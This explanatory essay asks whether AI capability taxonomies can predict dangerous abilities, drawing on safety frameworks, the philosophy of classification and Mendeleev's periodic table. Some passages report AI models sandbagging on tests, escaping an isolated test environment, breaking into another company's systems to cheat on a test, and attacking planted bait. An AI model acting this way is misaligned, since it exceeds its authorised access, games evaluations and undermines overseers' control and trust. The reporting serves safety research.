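# Can capability taxonomies predict which dangerous AI abilities arrive next?

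## Dangerous capabilities and the three things a forecast can say

A capability taxonomy sorts the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems into kinds. Some taxonomies are plain lists, such as the short lists of hazardous abilities that AI companies watch for in their own models. Others rank abilities by difficulty or show which ones a system needs before it can gain another. Companies and governments use taxonomies mostly to decide what to test. Whether taxonomies can also predict which dangerous ability will arrive next is a separate question.

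Predicting which abilities will arrive next matters because testing has to start early, and nobody can test for an ability that nobody has thought of. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, therefore lists working out which evaluations people will need as one use of forecasting. Governments face a wider problem, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed. A reliable forecast would ease that dilemma. But some abilities emerge unexpectedly during training, and the report defines these "emergent capabilities" as hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

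OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

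A capability is what an AI system can do when someone sets it up to do its best at a task. The same model does better with software tools, good instructions and more time, so a poor result may reflect a poor test rather than a missing capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. The gap between them can stay hidden for a long time. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. Models can also perform worse in tests than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

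*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a propensity as what a system tends to do. Examples include risk aversion and a habit of answering questions without knowing the answer.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For capabilities they use a standard model from psychological testing:

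P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply success gives way to failure as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half, and more ability never lowers it. A propensity differs because a system can have too much of it as well as too little. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both do worse on average. The model for propensities therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only within a band. If the band has no upper limit, the formula becomes the one for capabilities.

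Capability and propensity can also move in opposite directions, so correctly forecasting a capability is not enough to forecast what a system will do with it. After some of its models broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and planted bait in the surrounding infrastructure to see whether a model would attack it instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra, which is considerably better at hacking, never did. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so the figures do not describe ordinary use.

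### When an ability becomes dangerous

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a useful test: a skill counts as dangerous once it "materially weakens a constraint" on some realistic route to harm. The constraint might be expertise, money, materials or time. By this test, an impressive skill need not be dangerous, and the danger depends on who has the system. A state laboratory and a curious teenager lack different things, so the same model may supply what one lacks but not what the other lacks.

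Cyberattacks are limited mainly by skilled labour, and AI can supply much of it because the whole operation takes place on computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in mentioned above. Its models had escaped an isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No malicious user had asked them to do this. A dangerous capability can therefore enable severe harm through misuse or through the system's own actions.

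Biology has more constraints, and AI does not weaken them all equally. In one study that CSIS describes, people without expertise who used an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Together, the results suggest that knowing what to do and doing it by hand were separate obstacles. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, though, so its result may not apply to the models of late 2026.

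Automated AI research is the least direct of the common examples, since it injures no one by itself. The constraint here is the supply of skilled researchers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes OpenAI's description of one worrying level, an effect like giving every researcher at the company a highly performant mid-career research engineer. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, singled out two separate abilities, fully automating entry-level AI research and dramatically speeding up AI progress. The concern is that automated research would bring other abilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them, and would make it easier for AI systems to escape human control.

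### Tests, safety frameworks and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, used to compare AI systems. A capability evaluation is any systematic attempt to find out what a system can do, and may use benchmarks, expert testing or trials with human users. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators also want to know how much the system adds to what a person could already do. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, and evaluators compare how often they succeed.

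A single score is seldom enough to determine a model's capability level, as OpenAI's testing of Astra illustrates. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability, and it may reflect memory, since the flaws could have been in the training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that were not yet public. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it built complete attack chains against both. OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra's level on all of these results.

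That level is defined in OpenAI's safety framework. Like other leading developers, OpenAI uses its framework to commit to particular safeguards if its models reach particular capabilities. The point at which a commitment takes effect is called a threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. Most of the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour.

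OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented pathways. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before a model at High is deployed, and while a model at Critical is still in development. For cyberattack, one way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention.

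Crossing a threshold can delay a company's work and restrict access to its model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run, citing both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face break-in. The large run restarted on August 28, and Astra came out on September 3, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Setting a threshold too low can therefore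 do harm, as can missing a danger.

The frameworks keep changing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February, and OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its own framework. Law has begun to matter too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Despite these revisions, a commitment of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that" can still be triggered only by an ability that somebody has described beforehand.

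### Which ability, in what order, and when

People often conflate three kinds of forecast about dangerous AI abilities: which ones will appear, in what order, and by what date.

Each claim helps with a different decision. An evaluator who knows which ability is coming can build a test for it. Knowing the order provides a warning sign. If systems always learn to find software flaws before they learn to run whole attacks, the first success at finding flaws is the time to prepare for whole attacks, whatever the date. A developer who knows the date can work out how long it has to get safeguards ready.

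OpenAI's framework was right about which ability would appear but gave no help in predicting when. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that the company first published the framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the levels that now concern it. Cyberattack was among the dangers the framework covered, and in September 2026 a model reached the Critical level in that category. This was not a very daring prediction, since plenty of people worried about AI and hacking in 2023, and OpenAI meant the document as a guide for planning. A reader in 2023 could not have used the framework to work out whether Critical capability was two years away or twenty.

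A set of thresholds can predict the order of levels within one danger, but not the order in which different dangers reach them. In cyberattack, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in February 2026, and Astra reached Critical seven months later. That order was to be expected, because a system strong enough for the upper threshold will normally have passed the lower one on the way. OpenAI's models were approaching High in biology in June 2025, months before the company treated any model as High in cyberattack, yet cyberattack was the first area in which a model reached Critical. Nothing in the definitions of High and Critical indicated that biology would not stay ahead.

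### A curve through past scores, or a map of abilities

The simplest way to get a date is to extend a curve. The forecaster plots past scores against time, fits a line and reads off where it will be next year. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an example from Anthropic. The company fitted a straight line to eight past results on an index of overall capability, ending with its model Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. The later Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above it, which is less than a month of progress at that rate. But Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the line, so a forecaster who relied on the line would have expected a model that strong months too late. Forecasters can also plot something more concrete than an index, such as the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own. The UK's AI Security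 Institute found in May 2026 that this length had been doubling every few months for cyber tasks. Both approaches need a series of past scores, so they cannot forecast an ability that nobody has measured, and a rise in a general index does not show which skills will come with it.

The rival approach starts from the relations between abilities. A capability map records that one ability is a component of another, or that one task demands more of some ability than another task does. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Zhou and colleagues (2025), in which written rubrics rate how much each task demands of several general abilities. A system's successes and failures on the rated tasks give a profile of its strengths, and comparing that profile with the demands of a new task predicts the system's result before anyone runs the test. In principle, a map could support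 claims about which ability comes next and in what order. If systems already have all the abilities around a gap in the map, the missing ability looks like a good candidate. Predicting when it will arrive would require other evidence, because difficulty and prerequisites do not measure time. A more basic problem is that a gap may mark an ability that is on its way or may only result from how somebody drew the map.

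## When an empty place in a classification is a prediction

Philosophers of science have argued for almost two centuries about when an empty place in a classification points to something undiscovered. They mostly had plants, chemicals and light in mind, but their arguments apply to any classification.

### Artificial and natural classifications

The standard example of an artificial classification is the system that the Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus published in 1735. Linnaeus sorted plants into 24 classes, mainly by the number and arrangement of their stamens, the male parts of the flower. He then divided many of the classes by the number of female parts. Anyone who could count could place an unfamiliar plant, but the system separated plants that are alike in nearly every other way. Sweet vernal grass has two stamens, while most grasses have three, so Linnaeus put it in the same class as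 lilac and sage. A botanist who knew only a plant's class could infer very little else about it. Many combinations of male and female parts matched no known plant, and these empty places in the system gave no reason to think that such plants existed.

Naturalists agreed by the 1830s that Linnaeus's system was artificial because it relied on so few features, according to *The strange inversion of natural classification* (2010), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts. Competing systems used many. In 1840, William Whewell, an English philosopher and historian of science, explained why using many features should help. He proposed that a classification is natural if the groups based on one set of features match those based on another. If leaves and seeds sort plants the same way flowers do, the groups probably reflect something about the plants and not just the botanist's choice of which features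 to use.

John Stuart Mill, Whewell's opponent on scientific method, made a similar distinction in *A System of Logic* (1843). White things have little in common except being white, whereas samples of phosphorus share a melting point, a density, a way of burning and other properties that chemists keep discovering. Mill used the word "Kind" only for classes like phosphorus. A chemist who identifies a new sample as phosphorus can infer many of its properties without testing for them.

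The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce looked for the source of such shared properties. In *Of the Classification of the Sciences* (1902), he called a classification natural when the idea behind it coincides with the idea that "determines the things classified to exist". Common descent is an obvious candidate for that idea in the case of living species. Philosophers have never settled what makes a kind natural, and Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, describes the whole tradition as in disarray. A practical test for empty places should therefore not depend on a definition of natural kinds.

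The French physicist Pierre Duhem suggested a way round the problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). For Duhem, a physical theory classifies the laws that experimenters have found. Optical theory, for instance, groups the colours of the rainbow with those from a prism and separately from those of a soap bubble, although all of them look alike. Duhem asked his readers to imagine betting on a consequence of a theory before anyone had done the experiment. Anyone willing to bet is already treating the classification as natural, because if it were only a clever arrangement of known laws, a new law would fit an empty place in it only by luck, and nobody should bet on that.

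Duhem's main example dates from 1819, when the French Academy of Sciences was judging an essay by Augustin Fresnel, who held that light is a wave. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, worked out from Fresnel's principles that the centre of the shadow of a small round disc should be as bright as if the disc were not there. The result looked absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the bright spot. Duhem also pointed to chemists who wrote down the structural formulas of compounds that did not yet exist, then made the compounds and found the properties they expected.

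Duhem thought that a classification could predict without a correct explanation behind it. René Descartes combined a sound law of refraction with a theory on which light travels instantly. When the astronomer Ole Rømer showed that light takes time to arrive, the theory collapsed but the law survived. Duhem was confident that physics was becoming "an increasingly natural classification" (quoted in *Duhem's Conception of Scientific Progress*, 1992), but he admitted that no experiment could prove it. A successful prediction makes it more reasonable to trust a classification, but it doesn't guarantee that the next prediction will succeed.

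### Categories that carry over to new cases

In a 1959 talk on psychiatric diagnosis, later reprinted as *Fundamentals of Taxonomy*, the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that good scientific categories have "systematic import". Linnaeus's classes lacked it. A category has systematic import when its members always or usually share many characteristics besides the ones that define the category. Systematic import is a matter of degree, and it depends on which general laws connect the characteristics.

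Hempel separated systematic import from the question of whether people can apply a category consistently. Cooper and Blashfield recount in *The Myth of Hempel and the DSM-III* that he first recommended clear criteria based on publicly observable characteristics, so that different investigators would sort cases alike, before turning to systematic import. Doctors can agree about which patients have a temperature above 39°C without learning who is infectious, who will recover or which drug will work. A diagnosis of tuberculosis supports inferences about all three. Agreement about how to sort cases is therefore no evidence that the categories predict anything. Hempel expected categories based on theory to replace those based on surface characteristics as a science matures.

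Nelson Goodman raised a deeper difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first statement implies that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

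Nobody expects a blue emerald, but it is hard to say why not. Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as a rigged word just because its definition mentions a date. He added a partner, "bleen", for things that are examined before the date and are blue, or are not examined before then and are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so "green" and "blue" would look like the rigged words to them.

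Goodman called predicates that support inferences to new cases "projectible". He argued that "green" is projectible because it is entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in countless past predictions, while nobody has relied on "grue". This describes sensible practice quite well, but it does not explain why the practice works, and it gives little help in a young field whose terms have hardly any track record. In a classification, someone can always draw categories that fit every known case and still go wrong at the first new one, so a perfect fit to the known members does not show that an empty place is in the right position.

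### Does a successful prediction count for more than a good fit?

If it is so easy to fit a scheme to what is already known, schemes that get something right in advance may seem to deserve extra credit. Whewell thought they do, because a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. Mill thought that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute from there to the present. John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921 and explained why prediction seems special. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the date of the proposal, gives the hypothesis its additional support.

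Still, scientists seem to care whether a prediction came before the data. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, consider a researcher who already has her data but pretends to be predicting it. Most people would regard this as serious misconduct. The natural explanation is that she is claiming more support for her theory than she has, which makes sense only if fitting known data supports a theory less than predicting new data does.

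Patrick Maher's coin-toss case is the best-known attempt to show why fitting known results might be worth less than predicting them. One person watches 99 tosses, which show no apparent pattern, then recites the results and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and her first 99 turn out to be correct. Both have put forward the same sequence, and the same evidence fits it, yet almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss.

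Maher's explanation is that her success is evidence of a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99, or about 1.6 in a million trillion trillion. Suppose the odds that she could predict the tosses were one in a trillion before the experiment. After 99 correct calls, they are about 600,000 trillion to one in favour. The person who recited known results would have matched them with or without a method, so his odds stay at one in a trillion, and his guess about the last toss is no more likely to be right than anyone else's.

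Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. Someone who only watched them can then forecast toss 100 about as credibly as someone who called them all in advance, because anyone can see the pattern. On Lange's view, the forecast's credibility depends on whether the parts of the hypothesis are connected, so that evidence for some of them is also evidence for the rest. Advance success matters in Maher's version because it is the only sign that something connects the tosses. Likewise, the known members of a classification are evidence that an empty place will be filled only if something connects them to it.

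Peter Lipton defended prediction in another way, by pointing to the temptation to fudge. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When experiments showed that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. That removed the conflict but clashed with chemists' other beliefs about matter. Only someone who already knows the result can be tempted into such a repair. Lipton argues that knowing someone fitted a theory to the data is a useful warning because scientists are poor judges of their own repairs, even if critics could in principle find the awkward ones by inspecting the theory alone.

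Evidence used to construct a hypothesis can still support it. Colin Howson gave the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Suppose somebody draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 300 are black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black comes from the data, and the data support it very well. The fit is informative because the background assumptions about random draws are already well established and only the proportion was unknown.

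John Worrall built his account of prediction on this kind of case. A theory has a core and some numbers that the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. Assuming that light is a wave, the pattern supports a particular wavelength, but it gives no further reason to believe the assumption. Physicists can then use the wavelength to predict the results of other experiments, and correct predictions do support the core.

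On this view, it doesn't matter whether the theory or the evidence came first. The ancients knew that planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but Copernicus still deserved full credit for explaining it, because the effect follows directly from watching planets from a moving Earth, while Ptolemy had to add adjustable circles to get it. Worrall similarly says that Fresnel's bright spot counted heavily because it followed from the core of the wave theory, and that it would have counted as heavily if everyone had already known about it. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account, once analysed, also gives the order of theory and evidence no scientifically significant role.

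Worrall's position seems the better guide to what makes an empty place credible, since it focuses on the scheme rather than on what its builder knew and when. But to apply it, we need to know which parts of the scheme are core and which are adjustable, and nobody may know that about a loosely worded taxonomy. Lipton's warning has more force in such cases, and a record of dated predictions is useful. Philosophers still disagree, partly over this issue, about how much Dmitri Mendeleev's predictions of unknown elements contributed to the acceptance of his periodic table.

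### Five questions about an empty place

None of these philosophers wrote a checklist for empty places. The five questions below are a synthesis of their arguments.

1. Is there a generating rule, one that fixes which places the classification has without looking at what people have already found? If somebody drew each place around a known member, Worrall's point applies and the members do not support the places.
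2. Is there an ordering variable that people can measure independently of the scheme? Without one, the designer can slide members along until the gaps fall somewhere convenient.
3. Does the empty place come with stated properties, beyond those that define it? This is Hempel's systematic import, applied to a member that nobody has seen.
4. Does the scheme forbid anything? Karl Popper complained that some theories could explain any conceivable observation. A classification with room for everything has the same weakness.
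5. Could a search fail? Somebody has to be able to say where to look, what would count as finding the missing member, and when an unsuccessful search should start to tell against the scheme.

An empty place is a prediction only if its properties are stated and a search for it could fail. Otherwise, no observation could show it to be wrong. A rule and an independent ordering variable are reasons to believe the prediction. Prohibitions affect how strongly a successful prediction supports the scheme, since a scheme that allows everything gains little support when something is found.

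The number of empty places matters too. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A classification with hundreds of empty places has the same problem. If a few of them fill up, its designer can claim a success only if they named those places beforehand.

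### A catalogue, a grid and a family tree

A rule that generates empty places in a classification is not enough to make them predictions. The Dewey Decimal system, which many public libraries use, divides knowledge into ten main classes, each class into ten divisions and each division into ten sections. This produces a thousand places, whatever books exist, and a few of them, such as 040, are vacant. But the rule concerns only the numbering, not what causes people to write books, so we can't use the vacancy at 040 to predict what a future book there would be about or to rule out any subject. The system still works well for helping people find books that the library already has.

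An empty place in a grid made by crossing two arbitrary lists is not a prediction, however scientific the grid looks. Crossing six wing colours with five continents, for example, gives 30 places for butterflies. If no purple butterfly were known in Europe, we could infer only that a butterfly filling that place would be purple and European, which are just the labels of its row and column. The grid also gives no reason to expect every colour on every continent. A collector who searched Europe for years without finding a purple butterfly would therefore have learned something about butterflies, but not that the grid was wrong.

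Crossing two lists can produce sound predictions. Gregor Mendel crossed peas that had round yellow seeds with peas that had wrinkled green ones. In a grid of shape against colour, the two parents fill two places and leave two empty, round green and wrinkled yellow. If shape and colour pass to the offspring independently, each missing combination should make up three sixteenths of the seeds two generations later, or about 104 of 556. Mendel counted 108 round green seeds and 101 wrinkled yellow ones. Such counts helped him establish the rule, but a breeder who already knows it can predict which combinations should appear and how often. If the true share is three sixteenths, the chance that 100 seeds would include no wrinkled yellow ones is about one in a billion, so finding none would be strong evidence against the rule. The grid works because its two lists correspond to how peas inherit their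 features.

Palaeontologists have also used a family tree of species to decide where to dig. In the late 1990s they knew of fish, about 380 million years old, whose fins contained some of the bones of a limb, and of four-legged animals about 365 million years old. Edward Daeschler, Neil Shubin and their colleagues reasoned that animals with features of both should lie in rocks of intermediate age, and that ancient stream deposits were a good place to look. They began searching suitable exposed rocks in the Canadian Arctic in 1999, and in 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, which is about 375 million years old, on Ellesmere Island. It had scales and fins, but also a flat head, a neck that could move separately from the shoulders, and bones in its fins that resemble a wrist.

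The tree does well on all five questions. Common descent provides the rule, since a chain of intermediate forms must connect two groups with a shared ancestor. Geologists can date rocks without a theory of how fish are related to land animals. The missing creature had a fairly detailed description, and the tree rules out many finds, such as a mammal in rocks of the same age. The search could also have failed, although one failure would have proved little. Very few animals become fossils, and the team spent several seasons in the Arctic before it succeeded.

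The dates were the weak part of the reasoning. In 2010 Grzegorz Niedźwiedzki and colleagues reported footprints from Poland, in rocks about 395 million years old, that they attributed to four-legged animals. Some researchers doubt that four-legged animals made them. If they did, limbs evolved some 20 million years before *Tiktaalik* lived, and *Tiktaalik* was a late survivor of the transition. The tree had still given the searchers the right combination of features to look for. But they had estimated the date of the transition from the oldest known fossils, and an older find could always push it back.

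## The periodic table: what it predicted and what it missed

The periodic table arranges the chemical elements so that similar ones recur at regular intervals. Several chemists drew up versions in the 1860s, including Lothar Meyer in Germany and William Odling and John Newlands in England. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published his first in 1869 and a much improved one in 1871. He became the most famous largely because he described elements that nobody had found, eight of which researchers later discovered. He also described several elements that do not exist, and his table had no place for the noble gases, an entire family of elements.

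### How the gaps arose

Mendeleev ordered the elements by atomic weight, which is roughly how heavy an atom is compared with a hydrogen atom. He then broke the sequence into rows so that similar elements fell into the same column, or group. In the 1871 table, an element's group depends on its highest oxidation state, which is roughly how much oxygen each of its atoms can bind. Sodium forms Na₂O, with half an oxygen atom for each sodium atom. The next elements by weight, magnesium, aluminium and silicon, form MgO, Al₂O₃ and SiO₂, and the ratio keeps rising by a half until it reaches three and a half at chlorine. It drops back to a half at potassium, the next element then known. These ratios define groups I to VII, and an eighth group holds metals such as iron, cobalt and nickel. Mendeleev adopted the oxide rule late. Stewart (2019) points out in *The limits of Mendeleev's insight* that in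 1869 Mendeleev had written that oxygen compounds could not serve as a guide.

Mendeleev left gaps in his table because he used both atomic weight and chemistry to place elements. After zinc (weight 65, group II), the next heaviest known element was arsenic (75). He put arsenic in group V, below phosphorus, because its highest oxide, As₂O₅, fits that group. By weight alone, it would have gone into group III, below aluminium. His placement left two empty places between zinc and arsenic, and he called the missing elements eka-aluminium and eka-silicon. "Eka" is Sanskrit for "one", and he used it to mean the next element of the same type.

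Mendeleev sometimes concluded that an accepted atomic weight was wrong. Chemists could measure how much of an element combined with a fixed amount of hydrogen or oxygen, but to get the atomic weight they had to multiply the result by the element's valence, the number of bonds it forms. For beryllium the measured figure was about 4.7. Most chemists assumed a valence of three, which gave a weight of about 14 and put beryllium next to nitrogen, which it does not resemble. Mendeleev assumed a valence of two, which gave 9.4 and put it above magnesium. He also doubled the weight of uranium, from 120 to 240.

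Mendeleev changed some atomic weights to fit his table. This is risky unless people can check the new values independently, as they could in these cases. Chemists later made a gas from beryllium and chlorine and used the gas's density to calculate beryllium's atomic weight, which showed that Mendeleev was right. He was wrong to lower tellurium's weight from 128 to 125 so that it would come before iodine (127), because tellurium is heavier than iodine.

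### Eka-silicon, worked through

Mendeleev estimated the properties of a missing element by averaging those of its four neighbours, the elements above and below it in its group and on either side of it in its row. He illustrated the method with selenium, whose atomic weight chemists already knew to be about 79. The weights of its neighbours, sulphur (32), tellurium (127.5), arsenic (75) and bromine (80), average 78.6.

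Eka-silicon was harder because one of its neighbours, eka-aluminium, was also missing. Mendeleev had estimated the weight of eka-aluminium at about 68. Together with silicon, tin and arsenic, that gives:

(28 + 118 + 75 + 68) / 4 = 72.25

Mendeleev did not show how he calculated eka-silicon's atomic weight, but he published a figure of 72. He published an atomic volume (atomic weight divided by density) of 13, close to 13.5, the average of silicon's 11 and tin's 16. Because eka-silicon belonged to group IV, he expected its highest oxide to contain two oxygen atoms for each eka-silicon atom. In 1886 the German chemist Clemens Winkler discovered germanium, whose properties matched most of Mendeleev's description.

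| Property | Predicted for eka-silicon | Measured for germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.3 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.47 |
| Atomic volume | 13 | 13.2 |
| Highest oxide | EsO₂ | GeO₂ |
| Density of the oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.70 |
| Boiling point of the chloride | below 100°C | 86°C |
| Melting point | high | about 950°C |

The atomic volume follows from the weight and the density, so it is not a separate success. In *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, Scerri and Worrall (2001) count the melting point as a failure because they consider 950°C rather low for a substance that Mendeleev expected to resist heat. He did much worse with gallium, the element that filled the place of eka-aluminium. Averaging would put its melting point between those of aluminium (660°C) and indium (about 155°C), but gallium melts at 30°C. Averaging works for properties that change smoothly from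 one element to the next, but the table doesn't show which properties do.

The method also left room for judgement. When Scerri and Worrall applied the averaging rule to gallium, they got a weight of 70.9, two or three units above Mendeleev's published figure, and he never explained the difference. For eka-boron, later called scandium, he relied mainly on the elements on either side, calcium (40) and titanium (48), whose average of 44 is close to the modern value of 45.

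### Eight successes and a disputed number of failures

Gallium, scandium and germanium were the only missing elements that Mendeleev described in detail. He gave others little more than a name and an approximate weight. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, counts five of these as successes.

| Mendeleev's name | Predicted weight | Element | Modern weight | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
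| Dvi-tellurium | 212 | Polonium | 209 | 1898 |
| Eka-tantalum | 235 | Protactinium | 231 | 1917 |
| Tri-manganese | 190 | Rhenium | 186 | 1925 |
| Eka-manganese | 100 | Technetium | 98 | 1937 |
| Dvi-caesium | 220 | Francium | 223 | 1939 |

The table did not predict the dates or order of these discoveries. Chemists found gallium four years after the 1871 paper, but technetium took 66 years. Technetium has no stable form, and researchers first identified it in molybdenum from a particle accelerator. Technetium's place in the table did not show that it would be so scarce.

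Five other casual predictions failed: eka-molybdenum, eka-niobium, eka-cadmium, eka-iodine and eka-caesium, with atomic weights from 140 to 175. All five fall where the lanthanides belong. These metals are so alike that chemists took more than a century to separate them all. Most form oxides with the same formula as aluminium's, so the lanthanides cannot be spread across eight groups that each have a different oxide.

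Stewart traces all five failures to one assumption about the length of the rows. Mendeleev alternated rows of seven elements with rows of eleven, which together make 18. That is the correct length for the part of the table that starts with potassium, but he reached it partly by luck, because counting copper twice made up for an element he did not know was missing. After barium the pattern breaks, because the lanthanides add 14 more elements. Mendeleev kept to his rows, which left a stretch of 18 places almost empty. He noticed that this could hardly be an accident, but he still expected ordinary relatives of molybdenum and iodine to turn up there.

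Elements with roughly the predicted weights do exist. Cerium, for example, has an atomic weight of 140, the weight predicted for eka-molybdenum. But cerium is not chemically related to molybdenum, so only the weight matched. The element that is related is tungsten, which Mendeleev had already placed further along in his table.

The last two failed predictions were of elements lighter than hydrogen. In 1904 Mendeleev proposed that the ether, the substance that many physicists thought carried light, was a chemical element. He proposed another element, coronium, to explain a green line in the light of the sun's outer atmosphere. Physicists later abandoned the idea of the ether and traced the green line to iron atoms that have lost many of their electrons.

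Mendeleev estimated the weight of the ether by extending a series of weight ratios between the noble gases, a family of unreactive elements discovered in the 1890s. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon, by his figures, 9.5 times as heavy as helium. The ratio rises by 0.59 and then by 7.35, which is 6.76 more. If the next rise is another 6.76 larger, it is 14.11, and helium should be 23.6 times as heavy as the ether. Helium has an atomic weight of 4, so the ether's would be 0.17 at most. This method amounts to drawing a parabola through three points, which is always possible, so the exact fit was no evidence that the series continued. The ether also had known elements on only one side, while eka-silicon had them on several.

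The historian of chemistry Eric Scerri counted eight successes against these seven failures and concluded that a success rate of about half is not outstanding. Stewart replies that the predictions should not count equally, because the first three were triumphs, the five lanthanide failures repeat a single mistake, and the ether and coronium had no real connection to the rest of the table.

Grouping the failures is reasonable, but the successes are not all independent either. They come from the same rows and groups, and Stewart admits that some luck was involved in francium and protactinium, which lie beyond the lanthanides. He is less convincing about the ether. Scerri and Worrall point out that Mendeleev worked as hard on the elements lighter than hydrogen as he had on gallium, and that he called their existence impossible to deny. We can discount those predictions because they extended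 the table past its last known member, which anyone could see in 1904, but not simply because they failed. Mendeleev did very well when he interpolated between well-understood neighbours and badly when he assumed that a pattern would continue.

### The family that had no column

The noble gases were a larger omission than any of the failed predictions. In January 1895 Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay presented argon, an unreactive gas that makes up about 1% of the air, to a meeting of the Royal Society in London. To place it in the table they needed its atomic weight, and for that they had to know how many atoms were in each molecule. They used the speed of sound in the gas to work out the ratio of its two heat capacities, one measured at constant pressure and the other at constant volume. The ratio, γ, was 1.66. An equation from the physicist Rudolf Clausius gives the share of the molecules'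 energy of motion that goes into travelling, as opposed to spinning or vibrating:

share = 3(γ − 1) / 2 = 3(0.66) / 2 = 0.99

Nearly all the energy in argon gas went into moving its particles from place to place, which suggested that argon consists of single atoms. Its atomic weight was therefore about 40. But potassium, at 39, was already in group I, and calcium, at 40, was in group II, leaving no gap between them for argon.

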